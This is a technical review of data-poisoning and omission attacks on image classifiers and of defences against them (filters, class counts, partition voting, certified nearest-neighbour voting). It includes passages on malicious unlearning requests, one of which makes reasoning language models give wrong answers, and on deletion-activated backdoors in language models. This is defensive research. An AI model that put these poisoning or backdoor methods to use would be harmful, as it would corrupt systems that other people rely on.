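In the white-box test, the attacker has the parameters of the victim, a ResNet-18. In the black-box test, the attacker still uses the ResNet-18, but the victims are a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2, and the score is the average of the two. The online leaderboard kept by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues gives different scores from their paper's appendix for four of the five attacks.

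| Attack | White-box, leaderboard | Black-box, leaderboard | White-box, appendix | Black-box, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 24% | 4.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2% | 4% |

Bullseye Polytope's 85% and 8.5% were measured against different victims, so the drop reflects two changes: the attacker loses access to the victim's parameters, and the victim has a different architecture. An earlier version of the benchmark tested attacks on a second ResNet-18, trained separately from the attacker's. Convex polytope scored 24% against the attacker's own network and 7% against this one, so much of the loss can occur without a change in architecture.

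### Comparing the omission attack with the benchmark

Only the omission results for MobileNetV2 and VGG11, which average 0.145, have counterparts in the benchmark's black-box test. The 0.25 result against ResNet-18 has no counterpart because the benchmark uses that architecture for the attacker's own network. The victim networks also differed despite sharing names, since Barash and colleagues took theirs from public libraries and the benchmark's were trained on CIFAR-100.

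The omission attacker could remove 50 images, whereas the benchmark's attacker could alter only 25. When Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 50 altered images, the versions of their attacks that used several surrogates at once reached 19.5% for feature collision and 22% for convex polytope in the black-box test. Both rates are higher than 14.5%, even though an attack counted as a success only if the victim gave the wanted label. If the surrogates included the victims' architectures, those attackers had an easier task than one who uses only GoogLeNet. Even so, altered images can do better than 8.5% against these victims.

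The definition of success also favours the omission attack. Barash and colleagues define it as "misclassification of the target sample", so any of the nine wrong labels counts, and they do not report how often the victim gave the label the attacker wanted. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine labels, the wanted label would account for only about 1.6 percentage points of the 14.5%. The real figure is probably higher, because the attack removes no examples with that label, but it could easily be below 8.5%.

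The difference between 14.5% and 8.5% could also be due to chance. The main text of the omission paper doesn't give the number of trials for CIFAR-10. With 50 trials per victim, as on MNIST, the 6-point gap would be about 1.5 times its standard error, and with 100 it would be about 1.9 times.

### Targets that were already misclassified

For MNIST and the film reviews, Barash and colleagues used only targets that the victim labelled correctly before the attack. They chose the CIFAR-10 targets at random and do not say whether they applied the same condition, so some of the CIFAR-10 successes may be images that the victim would have mislabelled without the attack.

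Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how often their transfer-learning victim models were wrong when nobody had tampered with the data. The table lists these error rates beside the omission results.

| Network | Omission attack, success rate | Benchmark's network, error rate without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 15% | 20.5% |
| VGG11 | 14% | 25.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 25% | 19.6% |

If any wrong label counted as a success and nobody screened out targets the network already misclassified, an attacker who removed nothing would succeed about 20% to 25% of the time against the benchmark's networks. Two of the three omission results are lower than that. Removing images is unlikely to have corrected so many errors, so Barash and colleagues either screened their targets or used more accurate victim networks. Their networks may well have been more accurate, because they were probably trained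 on ImageNet, which is far larger than CIFAR-100. But even a 10% error rate would account for two-thirds of a 15% success rate if the targets were unscreened.

This problem affects the benchmark much less because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only when the model gives the target the label the attacker wanted. Its VGG11 and MobileNetV2 models mislabel about 23% of test images on average, or about 2.5% for each wrong label, so an attack that did nothing would score about 2.5%. Bullseye Polytope's 8.5% is three standard errors above that. The other black-box scores in the appendix are between 3.5% and 4.5%, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

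When Xu and colleagues compared wanted labels, they excluded 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of a target and a wanted label because a clean model already gave the target that label. Half of their targets were images that networks often misclassify, so the proportion excluded would be lower for random images.

### How often retraining alone changes a prediction

Screening does not remove the problem entirely, because a network that labels an image correctly may mislabel it after retraining on the same data. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured how often two training runs disagree, which they call churn. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times, reaching about 91.7% accuracy. Pairs of runs disagreed on about 8% of the test images.

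The disagreement came from the random starting weights, the order of the training images, random distortions of those images and the hardware. Using the same starting weights in every run reduced it to just under 6%. Fixing the order and distortions as well reduced it to zero on CPUs but only to 3.7% on GPUs, where the same calculation does not always give exactly the same result.

These figures include images that a second run corrected. If two runs are equally accurate, as many images change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so at most half of the 8% changed from right to wrong. That half is about 4.3% of the images that one run labelled correctly, which is an upper estimate of how often an attack that did nothing would succeed against this network with screened targets.

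The rate could be higher for the less accurate networks in the transfer-learning tests. In the ResNet-32 experiment, the disagreement was about as large as the error rate. If the same were true of the benchmark's networks, retraining alone would mislabel up to about 12% of correctly labelled targets for MobileNetV2 and 16% for VGG11, close to the omission attack's 15% and 14%. This extrapolation is rough, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues warn that accuracy alone does not determine the disagreement.

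This figure is also probably too high for a victim model that trains only its last layer. With fixed embeddings and a penalty on large weights, logistic regression has a single best solution, and training should end up near it from any starting point. The base rate in the CIFAR-10 omission test could therefore be close to zero or above 10%, depending on how much of each victim model Barash and colleagues retrained and how accurate the model was.

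Overall accuracy can stay the same while predictions on individual images change. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) argues that differences in accuracy between CIFAR-10 runs are almost entirely due to the limited size of the test set. The paper trains many networks that differ only in their random seed, splits the 10,000 test images into two halves, and checks whether seeds that do well on one half also do well on the other. It attributes the differences in accuracy to networks that are about equally good but make largely independent errors on individual images.

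Suppose a given image has a probability p of being mislabelled in any one run. The chance that one run labels it correctly and the next does not is

$$p\,(1-p)$$

If an image is mislabelled in a fraction p of training runs, the chance that it passes a one-run screening and is then mislabelled after retraining is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. For example, suppose that out of 100 test images, 90 are never mislabelled and ten are mislabelled in half of all runs. The average accuracy is 95%. Screening with one run keeps about 95 images, and retraining then mislabels about 2.5 of them, all from the group of ten.

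### Controls for an omission attack

Researchers can reduce this base rate by screening the targets more strictly. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* uses 100 test images that five networks trained with different seeds all label correctly. An image that half of all runs mislabel has a 1-in-2 chance of passing a screen with one run and a 1-in-32 chance with five. The more recent *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* goes back to screening with a single base model, so more borderline images probably remain among its targets.

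To control for the effect of a smaller class, the researchers in the 2024 work also remove random images from the target's class. If a class of 250 loses 50 random images, a logistic regression without a weight penalty will multiply the odds of that label by about 200/250, or 0.8. With two classes, a target whose source label had a probability between 50% and about 55.6% would then change its label. Removing the 50 nearest images has to change more labels than removing 50 random ones to show that nearness matters.

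Random removal may have little effect when the training set is large. Ilyas and colleagues saw almost no effect when they removed random images from the full CIFAR-10. However, they removed only images with a datamodel weight of zero, which excluded the ones that mattered, and each class still had thousands of images left. With 250 images per class, a random selection is more likely to include an image the prediction depends on.

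The main text of the omission paper reports neither plain retraining nor random removal as a control for CIFAR-10. Without these controls, label changes caused by retraining could be mistaken for effects of removing the chosen images. The removal tests by Yadav and Chaudhuri illustrate this risk, since taking out one neighbour changed about as many labels as taking out twenty. A better experiment would train the victim model several times on all the data, several times without the 50 nearest images and several times without 50 random images from the same classes in the same proportions. For each set of runs, it would record how often the target received the wanted label and how often any wrong label. This would take little computation if only the victim's last layer is trained.

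### Easy and hard targets

Even with good controls, an average over random targets can hide large differences between them. Xu and colleagues studied these differences in the latest revision of their paper, from September 2026. For each of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes, they ran one attack for each of the nine other labels, 900 in total, and counted an attack as a success only if the target got the wanted label. They used a white-box attack called gradient matching, or Witches' Brew, which alters training images so that learning from them pushes the network's weights towards giving the target that label.

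Each attack altered 1% of the training images and was tested on eight networks trained from scratch. The success rate averaged 78.94% but varied widely between attacks, with 58.67% of them succeeding on all eight networks and 17.44% succeeding less than 40% of the time.

The success rate also depends on the test conditions. In the benchmark, the same attack with the same 1% budget succeeded in only 45% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The benchmark drew its targets from all ten classes and trained each network for 200 passes through the data, while Xu and colleagues used 40.

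Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which targets are vulnerable without attacking them. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions for the target across many clean training runs and across all stages of each run:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f_{j,k}(t) = y_t\}$$

Here M is the number of runs, N is the number of passes through the data in each run, and f with subscripts j and k is the network from run j after pass k. The term in the sum is 1 if that network gives the target t its true label and 0 otherwise. For CIFAR-10, M was 100 and N was 40. An image that networks learn early and rarely get wrong has an EPA near 1 and should be hard to attack.

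The table compares the images with the highest and lowest EPA. The transfer-learning tests used 250 images per class, as the omission experiment did. For these tests, Xu and colleagues kept only targets that all the clean runs labelled correctly at the end of training.

| Training | Attack | Success, highest EPA | Success, lowest EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, planes | Gradient matching | 47.3% | 93.8% |
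| Transfer learning | Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Transfer learning | Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

A network's final confidence was a much poorer guide to attack success than the history of its predictions. In one comparison, images with a high EPA and images with a lower EPA both had an average confidence above 99.8%, but gradient matching succeeded on 47% of the first group and 91% of the second.

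These comparisons use the extremes of EPA. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, or about 2% of the variation, and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. EPA also predicted success poorly on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the images with the highest EPA and 25% of those with the lowest, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues think the networks had learned too little from so few images for their training history to be informative.

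Computing EPA requires the target's true label. When that label is unknown, Xu and colleagues use the one the clean networks predicted most often and call the result the dominant prediction score. Among the 20% of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest scores, the most frequent prediction was correct 99.55% of the time.

### The choice of wanted label

Neither measure depends on the wanted label, although some labels are easier to induce than others. For ships, the average success of gradient matching ranged from 67% for the hardest wanted label to 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore propose two more measures, which can be computed from a clean network without running an attack.

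The poisoning distance is the size of the smallest single step, in the direction that makes the wanted label more likely, that changes the network's answer:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(t;\, w - \eta g) = \text{wanted label}\}$$

In this formula, w is the clean network's weights and g is the gradient of the loss when the target has the wanted label. A larger distance should mean a harder attack. The other measure takes the weights reached by this step and computes a lower bound on the share of poisoned data needed for training to converge to them. Each measure correctly ranked the hardest and easiest wanted labels for eight of the ten classes.

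The minimum share does not apply to an omission attack, because its derivation assumes that the attacker adds poisoned examples to the training set. EPA and the poisoning distance do not depend on how the attacker changes the data, so researchers could test whether they also predict the success of removals. Removal support varies widely on CIFAR-10, which suggests that omission attacks also have easy and hard targets, and no ranking can succeed on a target whose removal support exceeds the budget.

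### How averages can mislead

Altering more training images may not make up for a hard target. For ten CIFAR-10 targets with a high EPA, raising the share of altered training images from 1% to 5% increased the success rate of gradient matching only from 64% to 73%. For ten targets with a low EPA, altering 0.1% was enough for a 70% success rate.

An omission success rate of 15% could mean that the attack always works on 15% of targets, or that it works 15% of the time on every target. In the first case, an attacker with one particular target will probably fail however often the victim retrains. In the second, each retraining gives the attacker another chance. Training two victim models for each target would distinguish the cases, because the share of targets that both models mislabel would be 15% in the first case but only about 2% in the second.

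Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate on the hardest targets, because an average over random targets can make an attack look stronger than it is. The rate on the hardest targets is a good test of whether an attacker can change any prediction they like. To judge how exposed a system's weakest predictions are, readers also need the results for the easiest targets.

Those targets are also where a control matters most. One photograph of a car had an EPA of 0.0275, so clean networks almost never recognised it as a car, and attacks on it succeeded 98.61% of the time. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the label the attacker wanted, so the attack still had to replace one wrong label with another. If they had counted any wrong label, as Barash and colleagues did, an attacker could have scored nearly as well on this photograph without touching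 the training data.

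## How examples could be removed, and how a victim can notice or withstand it

Barash and colleagues removed images from their own copy of CIFAR-10. An outside attacker would have to control the examples nearest to the target input, which is harder than controlling a similar share of the data. Someone who controls a random 1% of the full CIFAR-10 can remove 500 images, more than twice the budget of 223, but those 500 will include only about two of the 223 images nearest to a given target. The attack is therefore most plausible where one party holds most of the data around the target.

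### Who could remove the chosen examples

A data supplier may be able to remove examples. If one hospital provides nearly all the scans of a rare condition, it can withhold those most similar to a particular scan, and the buyer never sees what is missing.

Web hosts have similar power over datasets that developers assemble by downloading pages. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others, which found that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, by buying expired web domains that the collection refers to. The concern was that the buyer would plant harmful examples. A buyer who left the images offline instead would be carrying out an omission attack, but scattered expired domains are unlikely to include a target's nearest neighbours, and victims that already have a copy of the images would be unaffected.

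The third route is a deletion request under a law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that their personal data be deleted. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning" to remove such data from trained models without retraining them from scratch. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) define exact unlearning as producing a model with the same probability distribution as one trained without the deleted example. If a victim meets that standard, a deletion request has the same effect as removing the example before training. Cianfarani and Cohen consider current unlearning methods unsuitable for large-scale use, so for now this route mostly threatens victims that retrain.

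Deletion requests can also give the attacker feedback. Cianfarani and Cohen call a requester adaptive if each request can depend on how the model changed after the previous ones. The nearest-neighbour attack chooses all the examples to delete in advance, but an adaptive attacker could query the model after each deletion and keep trying other examples until the target's label changes. A victim can prevent this by processing requests in large batches, as far as legal deadlines allow.

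Several people could carry out the attack together without showing each other their data. An example's cosine similarity to the target does not depend on the rest of the training set, so each person could compute it for their own examples and request deletion of those above an agreed threshold. A genetic search, by contrast, needs the whole training set.

Cianfarani and Cohen chose which training examples to delete using Shapley values, which estimate how much each example contributes to a model's performance. These deletions harmed image classifiers clearly more than random deletions did. They aimed to lower overall accuracy, so their experiments do not show that chosen deletions can change one particular prediction.

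### Studies of malicious deletion requests

*How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), a survey, describes attacks by Zhao and others that target individual predictions by choosing which data to delete. The deletions happen either in one batch or in a sequence spread over time to avoid detection. Both versions had high success rates on several datasets.

*Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack most similar to the nearest-neighbour attack. The attacker requests the deletion of genuine examples among a target's nearest neighbours, but chooses them by optimisation instead of taking the nearest first. The attacker aims to distort the model's confidence without changing its predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.10 to 0.34, while deleting random examples left it at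 0.10.

In the main version of this attack, the attacker knows the model completely. In the black-box version, the attacker trains several surrogates and chooses deletions that work on them. The 0.34 result also depends on a form of unlearning that adjusts the model's weights directly instead of retraining it, so part of the effect may come from that shortcut and not from the missing data.

Some attackers falsify their unlearning requests. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in federated learning, where clients such as banks train a shared model without pooling their data. One client tries to make the model give another bank's customer a low credit rating, without knowing the model's architecture or parameters. The client submits requests to unlearn altered versions of its own records, shifted towards the target customer's. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with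 0.3% malicious requests. A plain omission attack, which deletes the most influential genuine records, was ineffective, partly because the server combines updates from many clients.

The same distinction appears in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They attacked language models that write out their reasoning, trying to make them give wrong answers with convincing justifications. Requests with added text generally worked better than requests to delete genuine examples. The black-box attacker has neither the model nor its training data, so it selects examples from a similar dataset and asks the victim to unlearn those. The victim could refuse such requests if it checked whether it had ever trained on the examples.

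Attackers can also combine deletion with earlier tampering. In *Data Duplication* (2025), the attacker adds copies of someone else's data, then requests that the copies be deleted. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reviews attacks in which a deletion activates a backdoor planted before training. Deletion can also harm privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for certain tasks, someone who controls a few data points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by requesting the deletion of those points.

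Researchers have demonstrated malicious deletion requests on their own models, with varying knowledge of the victim. An attacker could also use such requests to remove a target's neighbours in order of cosine similarity, but these experiments did not test that.

### Why filters find nothing after an omission

Many defences search the training set for suspicious examples and discard them. Barash and colleagues call their attack immune to this kind of cleaning because it adds no examples to the training set and changes none.

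SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues developed, illustrates why. It is a strong defence against altered data and, like the attack, uses cosine similarity. The defender starts with a few examples that an expert has verified, by default 20 clean images and two poisoned ones for CIFAR-10. A network trained on other images computes the embeddings. For each remaining training example i, SAGE then estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

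$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau \cos(z_i, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau \cos(z_i, z_j)}}$$

The sums run over the verified examples. Each z is an embedding, g is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean example, and τ sets how much more the closest examples count. SAGE discards any example whose estimate is at least 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, with 500 altered images in each attack. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of them while discarding less than 2% of the training set, and it reduced attack success to 5% or less. It was less effective against the backdoors from *Wicked Oddities*, which still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time, down from about 90% or more. Han and colleagues also warn that an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, so that SAGE could no longer use the verified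 ones to find the rest.

After an omission, an expert who inspects the data will correctly find no poisoned examples. Every g in the formula is then 0, so every estimate is 0 and SAGE discards nothing. Having the expert verify more examples would not help, because all the examples left in the training set are genuine.

Filters that look for clusters have a similar problem. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, flag examples that are unusually close to their neighbours, because the attack they study adds tight groups of points. Removing examples increases the distances between neighbours, so the examples around the gap look less suspicious.

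A filter can make an omission worse if it discards examples whose neighbours mostly have a different label. Suppose six frogs and four ships surround a target, and the attacker removes four of the frogs. Each remaining frog's five nearest neighbours are now one frog and four ships, so a filter that checks five neighbours discards it too. Han and colleagues tested a filter of this type with as many neighbours as there are examples in a class. With 5,000 neighbours on CIFAR-10, a gap of 223 would make much less difference.

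### Records, counts and gaps

To detect an omission, the victim needs information about what the dataset should contain. The most direct source is a record, made when the data first arrive, of a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file) for each example. Comparing this record with the data just before training reveals every example removed in between, but not those a supplier withheld from the start. A missing example also doesn't prove an attack, because dead links and legitimate deletion requests remove examples too.

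A simpler check is to count the examples. Barash and colleagues concede that a victim who knows the dataset's size may notice an omission. An attacker who can also add data could restore the total with genuine examples from elsewhere.

Counting each class separately is more sensitive. If each of n examples belongs to a class with probability p, random variation in the class's size has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). An attacker who takes the full budget of √n from one class creates a shortfall, in standard deviations, of

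$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Measured in standard deviations, the shortfall in the class doesn't depend on the dataset's size. It is 2 standard deviations with two equal classes, 3.3 with ten and about 32 with 1,000. A victim with many classes should therefore notice the shortfall easily if it knows the class's usual share and the dataset's intended size. With two classes, the shortfall could be due to chance. An attacker can also make the removals harder to notice by taking fewer examples or spreading them over several classes.

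The victim can also look for a gap around an important input, though the distance to the nearest example is a poor way to detect it. If examples are spread evenly in d dimensions, the number within a given distance grows as the d-th power of that distance. Removing the 223 nearest examples makes the 224th the nearest, so the nearest distance grows by a factor of about 224 to the power 1/d. This factor is about 15 in two dimensions but only 1.3 in twenty, where the gap is hard to distinguish from the normal spacing around a slightly unusual input.

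Held-out data provide a better comparison. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training frogs and 1,000 test frogs, so only about one in six of the frogs nearest a target would normally be a test image. The region containing the target's 223 nearest training frogs should also contain about 45 test frogs. If an attack removes those 223 images, these test frogs would all be closer to the target than any remaining training frog.

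This test works less well if the victim's embedding differs from the surrogate's. If the two share half their neighbours, about 112 training frogs remain in the region, and test images make up 29% of the frogs there instead of 17%. The victim also has to know which inputs to check. A supplier who provides both the training and test sets can remove frogs from both.

### Partition voting

A victim can also limit the effect of an omission without detecting it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each example determines its part, so removing one example does not move any other and can change at most one model's vote.

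Suppose 50 models vote, 35 for "frog" and 15 for "ship". In the worst case, each removal makes one model switch from "frog" to "ship", which reduces the lead by two votes. After nine removals "frog" still wins by at least 26 to 24, but ten can produce a tie at 25. In general, the number of removals that cannot change the answer is at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c' < c})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

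In the formula, n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and c′ is any other class. The lower-numbered class wins a tie, so the formula adds one vote to any lower-numbered rival. The guarantee for the frog is therefore ten removals if "frog" wins ties and nine if "ship" does. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of nine covers nine removals but only four alterations.

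The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the examples, with or without a surrogate. It requires each model to be a fixed function of its training data, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seeds.

The table compares their results with the largest budget the omission attack allows. The guarantee shown is the number of removals or additions that at least half of the test images provably withstand.

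| Data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Guarantee | Omission budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 244 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 244 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 198 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 223 |

On MNIST, the guarantee exceeds the attack's budget with a moderate loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it is far below the budget, and the vote is right for only 70% of images, compared with about 95% for the undefended ResNet-18 in the tests by Han and colleagues. Using more models would not help, because each would be trained on fewer images, and the individual models are already too inaccurate to produce large majorities when there are 250 of them. The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, so covering 223 removals would take at least 446 models with about 112 images each.

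An attack beyond the guarantee may still fail, because the 223 images nearest to a target would be spread over the 50 models and each would lose only four or five of its roughly 1,000 images. But an attacker who knew the hash function could remove 22 images from each of ten models. If all of those images were frogs, each of those models would lose about a fifth of its frogs.

Levine and Feizi also have a version that learns features from every image without its label and splits only the labels among separate models. With 1,000 models, it reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. The guarantee does not cover removed images, because the method assigns images to models by their position in a sorted list, and removing one image shifts every later image to a different model.

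Later work improves the trade-off or extends the idea to other data:

- *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each example in several models in a structured way.
- *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* calculates how many changes each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to switch its vote. This gives stronger guarantees with notably few models, but only for changed labels and very wide networks.
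- *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked items, where the examples are not independent.
- *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies it to language models. An attack that altered 10% of the training data for one model succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time. Against a vote of 20 models, it succeeded at most 3% of the time.

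The last result supports the view that voting often does better in practice than guaranteed, although that attacker altered data rather than removing it.

### Guarantees for nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier already decides by vote, so it has a guarantee without any extra training. Jia and colleagues prove that its answer cannot change as long as the number of removed, added or altered examples is at most

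$$\left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + \mathbb{1}_{a > b}}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

In this formula, s is the number of votes a label gets among the K nearest neighbours, a is the winning label and b is the runner-up. Ties go to the higher-numbered label. With K = 50 and a vote of 35 to 15, the prediction is again guaranteed to withstand nine or ten removals, depending on which label wins a tie. In the worst case, each removed neighbour voted for the winner and its replacement votes for the runner-up.

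A large K can guarantee that the answer survives many removals. Jia and colleagues use K = 5,000 on CIFAR-10. If 1,500 of those neighbours vote "frog" and 1,000 vote "ship", removing up to 249 training examples, more than the attack's budget, cannot change the answer. But 5,000 neighbours are a tenth of the training set, and many of them have little in common with the input. Jia and colleagues found that increasing K lowers accuracy when there is no attack, but makes accuracy fall more slowly as the number of manipulated examples grows.

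To compare this classifier with partition voting, they adjusted the methods to have similar accuracy without an attack, which on CIFAR-10 meant using 500 models for partition voting. That accuracy was probably only about 50%, judging by Levine and Feizi's results for 250 and 1,000 models. The nearest-neighbour classifier had better guarantees at this setting, partly because an altered example can change two votes in partition voting but only one among neighbours. It loses this advantage when examples are removed, since each removal can change only one vote in either method.

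Better embeddings make the classifier more resistant to manipulated examples. When Jia and colleagues used embeddings from CLIP, the share of test images that the classifier provably labelled correctly despite 500 manipulated examples rose by 43%. They assume that nobody has tampered with CLIP. The embedding also has to stay fixed. If the victim retrained it on the reduced data, one removal could rearrange all the neighbours.

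Jia and colleagues also study a classifier that counts every example within a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Nothing takes the place of a removed example, so each removal reduces the lead by one vote instead of two. With a vote of 35 to 15, removing 19 "frog" examples still leaves "frog" ahead by 16 to 15. Against an attacker who only removes examples, this rule withstands about twice as many removals for the same lead.

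### Redundant data and vulnerable inputs

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) relates these guarantees to how much more training data a learner has than it needs. The conjecture is that if a learner needs n examples to predict an input correctly, a training set of N examples can withstand a number of manipulated examples roughly proportional to N/n. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if its models learn from as few examples as possible. Better learning from small datasets would therefore also improve security, because a victim could train more models without losing accuracy.

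Spare data protect a target only if the attacker can't remove them too. One supplier can withhold ten similar frog photographs, but if the ten came from separate suppliers, all ten suppliers would have to cooperate. Partition voting can use this by training a separate model on each supplier's data, so that a supplier can change only one vote, however many examples it withholds. With 50 suppliers and a vote of 35 to 15, the answer withstands nine dishonest suppliers. The drawbacks are that each model learns from only one supplier's data, which may be unrepresentative, and that an attacker who poses as ten suppliers can still produce a tie.

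A victim can also concentrate its checks on the inputs that are easiest to attack. Xu and colleagues recommend this and use measures such as ergodic prediction accuracy to find those inputs, but they assume the defender has clean training data. A victim whose supplier withheld examples from the start has no such data.

For deletion requests, the victim has the earlier data at least until it honours the request. It can train several models with the data in a batch of deletion requests and several without it, then compare their answers on a list of important inputs. It needs several of each because retraining alone can change a prediction. The comparison should include confidence as well as labels, since the attack by Qian and colleagues changes only confidence. If an input's label changes in nearly every run after the deletions, the victim may still have to delete the data, but it can have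 a person review that input or collect similar examples from another source.
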